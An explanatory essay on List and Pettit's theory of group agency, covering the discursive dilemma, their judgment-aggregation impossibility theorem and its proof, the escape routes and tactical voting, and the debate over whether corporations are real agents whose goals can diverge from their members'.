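# Group agency: how List and Pettit explain corporations whose goals part from their members' interests

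## What List and Pettit mean by a group agent

People often speak as though companies wanted things, saying that an airline wants to fly to Asia or that a bank wants to get out of mortgages. A central question in the theory of group agency, the part of philosophy that deals with organised groups acting as agents in their own right, is whether a company can want something that the people in it do not. Other usual examples of such groups are courts, churches, universities and states. Christian List, a philosopher and political scientist at LMU Munich, and Philip Pettit, a political philosopher who has held chairs at Princeton and the Australian National University, developed one of the leading accounts of them. In *Group agency* (2011), they ask whether these groups are genuine agents or only collections of individuals that give a misleading impression of unity. They answer that there really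 are group agents, "over and above the individual agents who compose them".

In *Group agency and social ontology*, a summary of the project on his website, List says that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. The members and their interactions make the group what it is, and the two philosophers do not believe in a group spirit that exists apart from them. List and Pettit add that good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and goals to the group as well as to its members. Some philosophers accept that such talk is useful but deny that it refers to anything real.

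### From a voting puzzle to a theory of agents

The theory began with a problem about how committees should vote. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, imagined a group whose members all agree that they should endorse a conclusion if and only if certain premises hold. They could debate the premises and then each vote on the conclusion, or they could vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow from the result. The choice matters because majority votes on connected questions can be inconsistent with one another even when every voter is consistent. Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, acknowledges that it generalises a paradox about judicial hearings that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had discussed in 1993.

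List and Pettit's first joint theorem, published in 2002, extended the difficulty from majority voting to a wide class of voting rules. Pettit drew the philosophical conclusion a year later in the essay "Groups with Minds of Their Own", and the two published further papers in 2005 and 2006. Their 2011 book combined this work, and in 2012 they replied to four critics in the journal *Episteme*.

List and Pettit came to agency through the study of voting, which shaped the formal part of their work. That part deals with attitudes a group can vote on as propositions, such as "the bridge is safe" or "we should build the bridge", and it has no term for how well anyone's life goes.

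### The three conditions, and a robot

What does it take to be an agent at all? List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates the book's definition. An agent is an entity, within some environment, that meets at least these conditions:

1. It has representational states, which encode its "beliefs" about how things are.
2. It has motivational states, which encode its "desires" or "goals" about how things should be.
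3. It has the capacity to act on its environment on the basis of these states, in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and therefore walks to the kitchen meets all of them. The book's own motivating example is a very simple robot whose only goal is to have the objects on a flat surface standing upright. Pettit describes how such a machine might work. Receptors continually scan the glasses, cups and bottles on a table top. When a bottle lies on its side, the scan changes the robot's internal state, which causes wheels to bring the robot to the bottle, a mechanism to grip it, and levers to lift it.

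The robot's representation is the state that varies with the bottle's position. The robot's motivational state is the standing disposition to set upright things that are lying down. This disposition shows in the pattern of behaviour, so we can identify it without finding a picture of an upright bottle inside the machine. If the bottle is moved further away, turned round or replaced with a squat cup, the robot moves differently but still sets the object upright.

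This flexibility separates the robot from a sunflower. A sunflower also reliably keeps facing the sun, but it copes with only one kind of change, the sun's angle. Pettit thinks it implausible to call the plant an agent. The boundary is a matter of judgement. He says only that the variations must be "more significant, intuitively", which leaves open how many kinds of change are enough.

An agent may also fail. Odd lighting may mislead the robot about where a cup is, which is a failure of belief, or the robot may nudge a glass off the edge of the table, which is a failure of action. Pettit requires only that an agent be reliable in normal circumstances.

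List and Pettit's definition is deliberately minimal. It doesn't require consciousness, language or emotion, though human agents have all three. When they say that a company wants something, they mean "want" in the same sense as when they say the robot wants the bottle upright. This makes the opening question easier to answer, because it becomes whether the company contains some arrangement that functions as a goal, and whether that arrangement could exist while the company's members have no matching goal of their own.

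### Markets, bathers and companies

People can produce a result together without forming an agent. The buyers and sellers in a wheat market together set a price that none of them chose, and the price responds to circumstances such as a bad harvest, which drives it up. But each of them is pursuing a private end, and what they individually want and know fully explains how the price moves. Saying that the market itself had a goal would add nothing to the explanation. List applies the same standard to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at a given moment, and sees no explanatory benefit in treating them as one agent.

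Joint action is closer to agency. Pettit's example is a group of people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Each wants to save the child, but no one is able or willing to try it alone. The obvious plan is to form a chain into the water, and everyone can see that if anyone starts, enough others will join. So they form the chain and pull the child out. Unlike the wheat traders, they share an aim and know that they share it, so we can quite naturally say that the group saved the child.

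Pettit still denies that the bathers are an agent. How would the group have acted, he asks, with a life raft lying nearby? And how would the same people have responded on a hike, on seeing a child stuck at the edge of a crumbling cliff? Nothing about the group settles these questions. One can guess what helpful individuals of this sort would have come up with, but that is a guess about the individuals, not the group. The bathers have a plan for one situation, but they lack what Pettit calls "a plan for making plans", a settled way of working out what to do as situations change.

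A company or a church has such a way. Suppose a ferry company loses its main harbour in a storm. Its objectives remain the same as before. Port agents report the damage, a manager with the authority to do so reroutes the ships, and the board decides whether to lease another quay. Somebody who knew the company's procedures well could predict roughly how it would respond, and the prediction would be much the same if half the staff had been replaced in the meantime. In the terms of the definition, the reports that the company accepts function as beliefs, its adopted objectives function as desires, and its employees carry out the action. Pettit cautions that the answer to "what would it do?" may be indeterminate in some respects, and that there is an answer only within the range of situations that the company's organisation equips it to handle.

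The test classifies groups by how they are organised, regardless of their size or how strongly their members share an intention. If the bathers met again the following week, agreed on a rota, bought a raft and chose somebody to direct rescues, they would be well on the way to becoming a lifesaving club, which could pass the test. List says that when workers strike, or villagers cooperate to provide a public good, the individuals remain the agents. But Pettit counts trade unions as group agents, so a group agent may organise a joint action in which the individuals remain the agents.

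### How members take part without sharing the goal

Unlike the robot's levers, a company's members have views of their own, which raises the question of how the company can act consistently. Pettit says that ants and bees manage this because each insect follows a more or less mechanical programme, but he does not think that people combine in that way. He thinks people form a group agent by acquiescing, which means that each plays the part the organisation assigns and accepts that others will play theirs. This applies to shareholders at a general meeting as well as to directors, managers and workers.

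Acquiescence must be intentional, but for Pettit this can mean only that a member foresees that the work will help the group. A clerk who processes invoices for the wage meets this condition without caring whether the company thrives. The clerk's participation need not be voluntary either. Pettit considers workers who join because they would otherwise starve. They may still join willingly if the terms are generous, and will probably join unwillingly if the terms are exploitative, but in both cases they count as members of a working group agent. A group can therefore pursue a goal through members who do not share it or even resent it.

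A group's goal need not come from its members wanting it. Pettit, drawing on the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, argues that members may instead authorise a spokesperson whose words determine what the group seeks and thinks. Because the members have agreed to act on those words, the spokesperson gives the group an aim by saying that it has one, rather than reporting on a group mind that already existed. Pettit concedes that a group under one permanent spokesperson is a poor example of a group agent, since it could just as well be described as a single powerful individual with many helpers. The more interesting groups form their views from many people's contributions, by voting, delegating and revising. The discursive dilemma arises again here, because simple majority voting can produce a set of views that no agent could act on.

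### Divergence of judgement, of goals and of welfare

To say that a group "departs from its members" can mean at least three things.

A group and its members diverge in judgement when they differ over what is true. For example, a hospital panel might record that a drug trial is acceptable even though two of its three members, if asked separately, would say it is not.

A group's goals diverge from its members' goals when the group and its members want to bring about different things. For example, a newspaper company might aim to be the cheapest paper in the city, while most of its journalists would prefer it to be the best but stay because they need the salary.

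A divergence of welfare is a gap between what a group pursues and what is good for its members. For example, a quarrying firm might meet its output target while the dust ruins the quarrymen's lungs.

A group can harm its members without departing from their judgements or goals. For example, the members of a religious order may believe in a severe fast and want the order to keep it, and the fast may damage their health. A group can also benefit its members by going against their wishes, as a pension fund may do by making them save more than they want to.

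Members have private goals, and they also have goals for the group. The invoice clerk wants a wage, which differs from the company's aim in a fairly trivial sense. The journalists' difference is more serious, because they think their company should have a different aim. It also matters whether some, most or all members disagree with the group's aim. Any large organisation has a few dissenters, and explaining them doesn't require a theory of group agents.

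### Which of these List and Pettit assert

List and Pettit (2006), in *Group agency and supervenience*, examine how a group's judgements depend on those of its members. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. List and Pettit argue that a group's judgements supervene on its members' whole sets of judgements, but that the group's judgement on a question does not generally depend only on what the members think about that question. Suppose eight of ten directors think a merger unwise. An outsider generally can't infer the board's position from this, because it may also depend on what the directors think about the price, the debt and the law. List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgement on a question may not be "directly continuous" with what its members each think about it.

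"May" expresses a possibility. Pettit makes a stronger claim in 2023, that the group's voice "has to endorse a proposition that a majority rejects". But this necessity holds only for a group whose majority votes are already inconsistent. If the votes are consistent, the group can adopt them all and need not depart from its members' views. Any group that decides many connected questions by majority risks inconsistency, but the argument cannot settle how often it occurs.

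They claim less about goals. Some of the argument carries over, since a group can vote on "we should expand abroad" just as it votes on "demand abroad is growing", and Pettit includes the aims a group should pursue among the questions that Hobbes's majority would decide. List adds that a group can still be an agent when its members disagree about its objectives, even in lasting power struggles, so long as we cannot explain what it does without treating it as one. He also says that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a self-interested utility-maximiser better than any human being does. If he is right, the firm has a more single-minded set of goals than the people who run it. These passages allow a group's goals to diverge from its members' goals and make this look unsurprising, but List and Pettit do not say in them how large the divergence usually is, or that it grows.

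Pettit writes that when a group resolves an inconsistency by overruling one of its own majorities, the members remain ultimately in charge, and the group's autonomy does not deprive them of their power. That seems right for a small committee that argues the matter out. It is less comforting for the worker who joined to avoid starvation, since members can be in charge collectively even when most of them have very little say.

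List and Pettit's formal results are about consistent judgements, not welfare, so they cannot show that companies make their members worse off. The two treat welfare as a moral matter. In *Corporate Realities and Democratic Ideals*, a public lecture, Pettit argues that the concerns and interests of individual citizens should always come before those of corporate bodies. He thinks corporate bodies should have rights, but on a different basis and in a narrower range than individuals. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) argues tentatively, using a theory that ties consciousness to the integration of information, that group agents have no conscious experience. If he is right, anyone who thinks that welfare consists in how life feels from the inside should conclude that a company has goals but no welfare, and that when its goals damage its members, the company itself neither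 suffers nor benefits.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A proof can show that a group's judgements can differ from its members' judgements, but only court records and experiments with real committees can show how often they do. For claims about goals, researchers have to study how organisations assign tasks and how they reward and replace people. Claims about welfare rest on cases, mainly corporate disasters, in which an investigator must establish both that people were harmed and that the company's pursuit of its own goals caused the harm, rather than one manager's negligence or bad luck.

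## The theorem: how a group can hold a view that its members reject

### Three majorities with no member in common

List and Pettit's proof of their claim about judgement builds on a small voting example. Three judges vote on two propositions, p and q, and on the conjunction "p and q". In a breach-of-contract case, p might be that a valid contract existed, q that the defendant broke it, and "p and q" that the defendant is liable.

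| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | no |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each voter's answers are consistent. Voter 2, for example, thinks there was a contract but no breach, and so thinks the defendant isn't liable. The discursive dilemma is that the majority's answers can still be inconsistent, as they are here, where most voters accept p and most accept q, but most deny that both are true.

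The inconsistency comes from how majorities overlap. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. So if majorities accept two propositions, somebody accepts both, and if that person is consistent, the two propositions cannot contradict each other. But three majorities need not share a member. Here voters 1 and 2 accept p, voters 1 and 3 accept q, and voters 2 and 3 reject the conjunction, so no voter belongs to all three majorities.

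*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) gives the general condition. Majority judgments can be inconsistent whenever the questions before the group allow a set of three or more answers that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection from the set could be. The condition also applies outside law. In List's other example, a government votes on three propositions: it can afford a deficit; if it can afford one, it should spend more on health care; and it should spend more on health care. If a third of the ministers accept all three propositions, a third accept only the first and a third accept only the second, majorities accept both reasons for the spending but reject the spending.

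### The workers and the electrocution guard

Pettit's own example has a more striking result. The employees of a company own it jointly, and they must decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on a safety measure, perhaps a guard against electrocution. They agree to make the sacrifice if and only if the danger is serious, the measure would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. After discussion, three workers hold these views:

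| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Make the sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each worker rejects a different premise, so every premise passes by two votes to one. Under a premise-based procedure, the workers vote on each premise and derive the conclusion from the results. The group then gives up the pay rise although all three workers oppose doing so, whereas in the contract case at least one judge agreed with the verdict.

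Two of the three workers support each of the group's reasons, so the result is less arbitrary than it sounds. Worker 1 opposes the sacrifice only because he thinks the guard won't work, and both his colleagues think it will. A defender of the decision could say that the group followed the majority on every point of fact.

But the workers could also reason in the other direction, treating their unanimous opposition to the sacrifice as settled and concluding that one of the premises must be false. They could not use the votes to decide which one, because each premise has the same support.

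### How probable the dilemma is

In *Leviathans Welcome!*, a review of List and Pettit's book, Paskalev (2011) imagines a family of three deciding whether to buy a car. The purchase depends on whether they need one and whether they can afford one. Paskalev thinks that, more often than not, voting on these premises will give a different result from voting directly on the purchase.

A short calculation suggests that the two methods usually agree. If each person's view on each premise is like the toss of a fair coin, each person has one of four equally likely pairs of views, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations for the family. The two methods disagree only if one person accepts both premises, another accepts only the need and the third accepts only that they can afford it. Three people can hold these views in 6 ways, so the probability of disagreement is 6/64, or about 9%. Even if each person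 is certain to hold one of these three pairs of views, with equal chances of each, the probability rises only to 6/27, or about 22%. The workers' pattern, where everyone rejects the conclusion, is much rarer. With coin tosses on three premises, it occurs in 6 of 512 cases, or about 1.2%.

The dilemma can be much more likely in larger groups. Suppose each member has a 60% chance of accepting p and, independently, a 60% chance of accepting q. The probability of the dilemma is then about 12% for three voters and about 40% for eleven. It approaches certainty in a very large group, where about 60% accept each premise but only about 36% accept both, and therefore the conclusion. If the chance of accepting each premise is 80% instead, about 64% accept both, and the dilemma almost never occurs in a large group.

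People often accept or reject related premises together instead of forming each opinion at random, which makes the dilemma rarer than these figures imply. So the calculations mainly show that its frequency depends heavily on how opinions are distributed.

### The theorem and its proof

It would be natural to blame majority voting and look for a better aggregation procedure. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that a large class of alternatives fails too. They considered any group of two or more people who must judge at least p, q, "p and q" and the negations of these. They then asked whether any procedure could meet the following conditions:

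- Universal domain: the procedure yields a result for every possible combination of members' judgements, provided that each member's own judgements are complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: if members exchange their sets of judgements with one another, the group's judgements stay the same. Nobody's opinion has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition. If exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group must accept both or reject both.
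- Complete and consistent output: for every proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation, and everything the group accepts could be true together.

In the 2002 paper's slightly longer version of the last condition, "consistent" means only that the group never accepts both a proposition and its negation. A separate requirement, deductive closure, is that the group accepts whatever follows from its other judgements. Together, the two requirements amount to consistency in the ordinary sense.

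The theorem is that no procedure meets all these conditions. The contract votes are enough to prove this for three voters, with "not both" in place of "p and q".

| | p | q | not both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 2 |

1. By universal domain, the procedure must give a result for these votes.
2. By anonymity, only the number of supporters matters, not who they are. By systematicity, the level of support that is enough for one proposition is enough for any other. Each of the three propositions has two supporters, so the group must accept all of them or reject all of them.
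3. If the group accepts all of them, it accepts p, accepts q and denies that both are true, which is inconsistent.
4. If the group rejects all of them, completeness requires it to accept their negations: "not p", "not q" and "p and q". That is inconsistent as well.

The proof does not assume that two votes out of three are enough to pass a proposition, so it rules out every procedure that meets the first three conditions, even one that accepts whatever a minority believes.

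We can extend the proof to any larger odd number by adding voters in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to p, one to q and one to "not both", so the three propositions still have equal support. The proof is easier for even numbers. If half the members accept "p and q" and half reject it, the proposition and its negation have equal support, and the group must accept both or neither. List and Pettit acknowledge that this case is unsurprising because it involves ties, which the odd case does not.

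They also point out that real people are seldom as consistent as the theorem assumes. Allowing members to hold inconsistent views doesn't solve the problem, because the procedure must then handle more combinations of views, including the one on which it already fails.

The theorem depends on judgements being yes or no. A group that averaged its members' probabilities would never become incoherent in this way. In the contract case, if each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, the group would give p a probability of two thirds, q two thirds and the conjunction one third, and these figures are compatible. But if the group has to act on them, and accepts whatever it considers more likely than not, it again accepts p and q and rejects the conjunction.

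### Weakening systematicity

Systematicity is the condition most open to objection, and List and Pettit called it demanding in their original paper. List splits it into two parts. Independence requires that the group's judgement on each proposition depend only on the members' judgements on that proposition. Neutrality requires that the same standard apply to every proposition.

Many sensible groups would reject neutrality. A safety board might certify an aircraft only if every member agrees, so that one member's doubt is enough to stop it. A veto rule like this solves the contract case. The group accepts p, q or "p and q" only when everyone accepts it, and otherwise accepts its negation. The resulting judgments are always complete, and they are consistent because everyone accepts the conjunction exactly when everyone accepts p and everyone accepts q. Members have equal weight, and the group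 decides each question separately. But one person can block anything, so the judges would have to declare that there was no contract and no breach, even though two of the three believe there was a contract and two believe there was a breach.

Theorems that assume only independence therefore need stronger assumptions about the questions. In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) proved one impossibility theorem that assumes systematicity and another that assumes independence. The independence theorem also assumes that the group adopts any view its members hold unanimously. Under its assumptions, the only possible procedure is a dictatorship, in which the group always copies one fixed person's judgements.

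The main requirement on the questions is that a chain of inferences must lead from any answer to any other, where each inference may use further answers as assumptions. The contract questions fail this requirement. From "not p" the judges can infer "not both", and from "not both" together with p they can infer "not q". But a chain that starts with a rejection leads only to more rejections, which makes the veto rule possible. A more technical requirement is that some minimal inconsistent set of answers must become consistent when an even number of them change to their opposites. The contract questions meet this requirement, since p, q and "not both" become consistent if p and q change to "not p" and "not q".

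Rankings of three or more options meet both requirements. Suppose three people rank the options x, y and z. One ranks them x, y, z; another y, z, x; and the third z, x, y. Majorities then prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, so the group's preferences form a cycle. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered this paradox, and List treats it as another instance of the court's problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no procedure for combining such rankings satisfies a short list of apparently reasonable conditions. Dietrich and List derived Arrow's theorem, for rankings without ties, from their independence theorem.

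How much trouble a group faces therefore depends on how its questions are connected, not on how many there are. A committee with a checklist can remain consistent by giving every member a veto, but even vetoes won't keep a committee consistent if it ranks projects by deciding each comparison separately. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) reports that theorists already knew which sets of questions force dictatorship under these conditions, but had only partial answers about which sets allow stronger guarantees, such as anonymity.

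### The ways out and their costs

A group must break at least one of the conditions to have consistent views, and List and Pettit sort the possible remedies by the condition each breaks.

Majority voting can produce consistent group judgements when the members' opinions follow certain patterns. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) identifies one such pattern, called unidimensional alignment. Opinions are aligned in this way if the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the group's judgements match that person's and are consistent if that person's are. The contract voters can't form such a line. Each of p, q and "not both" is rejected by a different voter, and a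 lone opponent must stand at one end, so all three voters would need to stand at an end of a line that has only two.

This remedy gives up universal domain, and with it the group never departs from the majority view on any issue. But a group can't require its members to have well-aligned opinions. Discussion may help, though List and Pettit cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on group polarisation as a reason for doubt.

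Giving up anonymity is simpler. One person's judgements become the group's, so the group is consistent if that person is, but the other members' views no longer count. In a milder version, the appointed person decides only when majority judgements conflict, and the members can appeal. List and Pettit think many corporations implicitly work like this. The directors have the authority to keep the company coherent, whatever its members think, though in a commercial company shareholders can still revolt against them.

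Most of the other procedures give up systematicity. Under the premise-based procedure, members vote on logically independent premises, and the group accepts the conclusion that follows. This keeps everyone's votes equal and lets the group explain its decisions. But the group may reach a conclusion that nobody supports, and members may disagree about which propositions to treat as premises. One worker may think it obvious that the group can't afford the guard and reason backwards from that to the premises, while another wants to start from the danger. List and Pettit admit that there is no independent criterion for which propositions should come first.

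A conclusion-based procedure avoids this argument because the group votes only on what to do. The workers would keep their pay rise but have no collective view on whether the danger is serious, so the output is incomplete. A court that must publish reasons could hardly operate this way, and the workers would find it awkward if an inspector asked why the company had refused the guard.

Paskalev mentions three further procedures from List and Pettit's book: sequential voting, a division of labour over premises, and the straw vote.

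In sequential voting, the group takes questions one at a time and treats earlier answers as binding, so the order can change the result. If the three judges vote on p and then on q, they accept both and must accept the conjunction. If they vote on p and then on the conjunction, they accept p, reject the conjunction, and must reject q. If they vote on q and then on the conjunction, they accept q, reject the conjunction, and must reject p. The same opinions produce three different sets of group judgements, and whoever decides the order can choose among them.

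Most groups make some decisions in sequence, because they act over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, each time by majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier commitments bear on that decision whatever a majority thinks. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, concludes that the dilemma will arise for any group that avows purposes. Like his later claim about overruled majorities, this holds only where majorities conflict. But every new commitment adds another chance of conflict, so a long-lived group has more reason to worry than a committee that meets once.

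A distributed premise-based procedure divides the premises among the members, usually according to expertise. An engineer might judge the danger while an accountant judges whether the loss is bearable. This breaks anonymity as well as systematicity, and the outcome can depend on who judges which premise. If the three workers take one premise each, there are six ways to assign them, and the group makes the sacrifice only in the two where nobody receives the premise that he rejects. Large organisations can hardly do without some version of this procedure, because it lets people judge only what they know about.

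A supermajority rule prevents contradiction but gives up completeness. If there are k questions to settle, a group can accept a proposition only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept it. For p, q and "p and q", that means more than two thirds. Suppose the group accepted three propositions that could not all be true. Fewer than a third of the members would reject each one, so all the dissenters together would make up less than the whole group. At least one member would therefore accept all three, which no consistent person does. The same reasoning works for any k.

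But the group will often have no opinion. With three voters, "more than two thirds" means all of them, and so does the threshold for the workers' four questions. The workers would unanimously reject the sacrifice but take no position on any premise. List and Pettit think that a group that can act only when its members largely agree would get nothing done in most situations.

A high threshold doesn't guarantee that a group agrees with its members either. Suppose a group of 100 accepts whatever more than two thirds of its members accept, and 70 accept p, 70 accept q and 40 accept both. The group then accepts p and accepts q, but the threshold alone gives it no view on "p and q". If it also accepts what follows logically from its views, it accepts "p and q", which 60 members reject.

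The straw vote is closest to how people behave in meetings. The members take a provisional vote on each question and check the result against what the group has already accepted. If the views conflict, they discuss whether to revise the new view or an old one. No formula fixes the result, so two groups whose members have the same opinions may resolve the conflict differently. The straw vote gives members more control than the other procedures do, but it takes time, requires somebody to notice the conflict, and may end in deadlock.

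A group could also tolerate the inconsistency, or refuse to accept what follows from its own views. List and Pettit dismiss both options because they think such judgements could hardly guide action.

### Voting against a premise one believes

All these results assume that members vote honestly, but under the premise-based procedure they may have a reason not to.

In the contract case, if everyone votes honestly, both premises pass and the court finds the defendant liable. Voter 2 thinks this verdict is wrong, because he believes there was a contract but that the defendant did not break it. If he votes against p, only voter 1 still supports it, so the premise fails by two votes to one and the court clears the defendant. Voter 2 gets the verdict he thinks is right by misstating his belief about the contract. Voter 3 could do the same by voting against q.

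In the workers' case, any one of the three can block the sacrifice in this way. Worker 1 voted that the guard would not be effective and lost, but he can still vote that the danger is not serious. His colleagues have the same incentive. If all three vote "no" on everything, they keep their pay rise, and the group's official view is that electrocution poses no serious danger, which two of its three members don't believe.

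Whether members vote like this depends on what they care about. A worker who mostly wants the raise has a clear motive to do so, while one who wants the group to record the truth about the danger, perhaps because the record will guide next year's decisions, has much less reason to.

Members would not be tempted to vote falsely if the group's judgement on each proposition depended only on the votes on that proposition (independence) and extra support never hurt a proposition's chances. A false vote on p could not change the conclusion, and could only move the group's view of p away from the voter's own. Giving up independence to stay consistent therefore exposes the group to tactical voting. Conclusion-based voting on a single proposal doesn't have this weakness, since members can influence the result only by voting for the side they favour.

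Tactical voting also moves the group's conclusion back towards what its members want, but it moves the group's stated reasons away from what they believe. Some critics of List and Pettit use this to argue that group agents are not real.

### What settles the group's view

Honest votes, then, can produce a group judgement that no member shares. That judgement is still a function of the members' attitudes in the strict mathematical sense, because under the premise-based procedure the members' answers to all the premises determine a single result. Paskalev denies that such attitudes are a function of the members' attitudes, which comes close to treating the judgement as wholly independent of the members.

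A narrower kind of dependence fails, because the members' opinions about the sacrifice don't determine the group's decision about it. Another three workers could use the same procedure and all think the danger trivial, while agreeing that the guard would work and that the loss is bearable. Both groups would then oppose the sacrifice by three votes to none, but the original group would make it and the second would refuse it.

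The members' opinions on all four questions together determine the group's view on each one. List and Pettit call this dependence holistic supervenience. It lets them say that a group's view on a question can differ from its members' views, even though the group consists only of its members and the way they are organised.

Someone who knew every member's opinion on every question would still need to know the organisation's rules, and perhaps read the minutes of the meeting, to work out what the group thinks. The same three workers, with the same opinions, would keep their raise if they voted on the conclusion and lose it if they voted on the premises. Under sequential voting, the result also depends on the order in which they take the questions, and under a straw vote it also depends on their discussion.

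### What the theorem leaves open about goals and welfare

The theorem also applies to goals that a group votes on because, as List notes, "accepting" a proposition could mean wanting it to be true rather than believing it. Suppose the owners of a ferry company vote separately on whether to run a night service, whether to keep the crew at its present size, and whether to rule out doing both. A different majority could want each of these, but the company cannot satisfy all three, so it would have to give up something that most of its owners want.

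The theorem doesn't cover members' private interests, such as a crew member's wish to be home by six. It also deals only with procedures that start from members' attitudes, so it doesn't apply to an objective that a founder wrote into the charter, or to one that survives because managers get bonuses for pursuing it. Nor does it show which way a group's views will diverge from its members' views, so it gives no reason to expect a group to be more likely than its members to favour profit, growth or its own survival.

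The pay sacrifice that all three workers oppose might leave them better off by saving one of their lives, or worse off if they give up a raise for a guard that doesn't work.

Voting on the premises can overrule the workers, yet it sometimes serves them better than voting directly on the sacrifice. Suppose each worker has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, and that their errors are independent. If the danger is serious, the guard effective and the loss bearable, the group buys the guard about 48% of the time when it votes on the premises, but only about 27% of the time when it votes directly. If the danger is trivial and the other two premises are true, premise voting wastes the money about 13% of the time and direct voting about 6%. Which procedure is better for the workers depends on how likely a serious danger is, and on how bad a lost pay rise is compared with an electrocution.

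## The philosophical case that group agents are real, and the case against

The three workers' company buys a safety guard that none of the workers wants to pay for. We could describe the workers as the only agents here. They agreed on a voting rule, got a result they didn't want, and put up with it. List and Pettit think this description leaves something out, because the company itself now holds a view about the guard and will act on it. Most of their critics accept the votes and the theorem but deny that the company is an agent in its own right.

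### The argument from explanation

Someone who doubts that companies have intentions may say that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for a claim about Microsoft's managers, directors or shareholders. List replies with an argument that starts from how social scientists explain things. It has two premises:

1. For certain organised groups, we cannot make sense of what they do unless we treat them as agents with intentions.
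2. If we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has that property.

He concludes that we have a provisional justification for believing that these groups really are agents.

The first premise is partly a claim about what social scientists do. Economists apply the standard model of rational choice to firms, and the "realist" school of international relations applies it to states. Scholars often model the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. The premise also depends on what counts as a good explanation, which is a question of method.

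The second premise comes from the naturalistic ontological attitude, the view that we should believe in the existence of whatever our best scientific theories require. For example, physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without electromagnetic fields, so we have reason to believe the fields exist. This justification is provisional because a later theory might not need the fields, or we might have some special reason to distrust the present one.

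If "cannot" in the first premise means "cannot even in principle", List and Pettit's own theory makes the premise doubtful. They hold that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions, so an observer who knew everything about the members and the procedures could presumably work out what the group would do. A weaker meaning fits their book better. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) quotes their warning that some patterns of collective behaviour "will be lost on us" if we look only at individuals. Suppose a ferry operator wants to know whether a rival company will match a fare cut. She will do better to ask what the company is trying to achieve and what it knows about its costs than to interview its four hundred employees, and her answer may well still hold if the chief executive changes.

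The weaker premise is easier to accept, but it supports the conclusion less, because a description can be useful without being true. For example, sailors can navigate well by treating the stars as points on a turning sphere.

### Being an agent and being interpretable as one

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an influential account of when we are right to treat something as an agent. Moen (2019) explains in *Redundant Group Agency* that Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature and our knowledge of what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we expect it to do what its designer built it to do, such as show an "L" on the screen when we press the L key. If water has spilled on the keyboard, only the physical stance gives the right prediction. From the intentional stance, we assume that the thing is rational,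 work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Predicting its next move from its physical parts would take an enormous amount of work, and might be impossible. But a decent player can often anticipate the move by assuming that the computer knows the rules and wants to win.

For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an agent. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen has applied this view, called interpretivism, to organisations. Moen reads List and Pettit's book as interpretivist too, because they compare the move from studying a group's members to studying the group with the move from the physical stance to the intentional stance.

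List has since taken a stronger position. He thinks an entity is an agent if it meets the three conditions in the book's definition. Our success in interpreting it as an agent is good evidence that it meets them, but doesn't make it an agent. This is a functional kind of realism, in which a state counts as a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of. A company's records and standing orders could therefore, in principle, play the role that neurons play in a person.

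Interpretivism and functional realism usually agree on whether an organisation is an agent, but they can disagree. If a company's owner secretly dictates every decision, outsiders could still predict its behaviour well by treating the company as an agent, which gives an interpretivist some reason to call it one. A functional realist could look inside and find that all the beliefs and goals are the owner's. Conversely, a company that hides its aims well might baffle every observer and still have aims. So List's view, unlike Dennett's, requires someone to find the arrangement inside the organisation that functions as a goal.

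### Hobbes's representative and the group that corrects itself

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that a crowd can count as one person without any such arrangement if its members have authorised a representative to speak for them. Colonists under a governor still have their own opinions, but he speaks for all of them because they have agreed to be bound by what he says. The colony promises and decides only by a kind of fiction, much as a guardian's signature can count as a child's. If the representative is an assembly, Hobbes takes the majority's voice as the voice of the whole.

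According to Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, List and Pettit call this theory "redundant realism" because it accepts that there are group agents but lets us say everything about them in terms of individuals. To say what the colony wants, we need only report what its governor says. List and Pettit reject both this view and the opposite tradition, which they trace to the German philosopher Hegel and call "animation theory", in which some mysterious force beyond the members brings the group to life.

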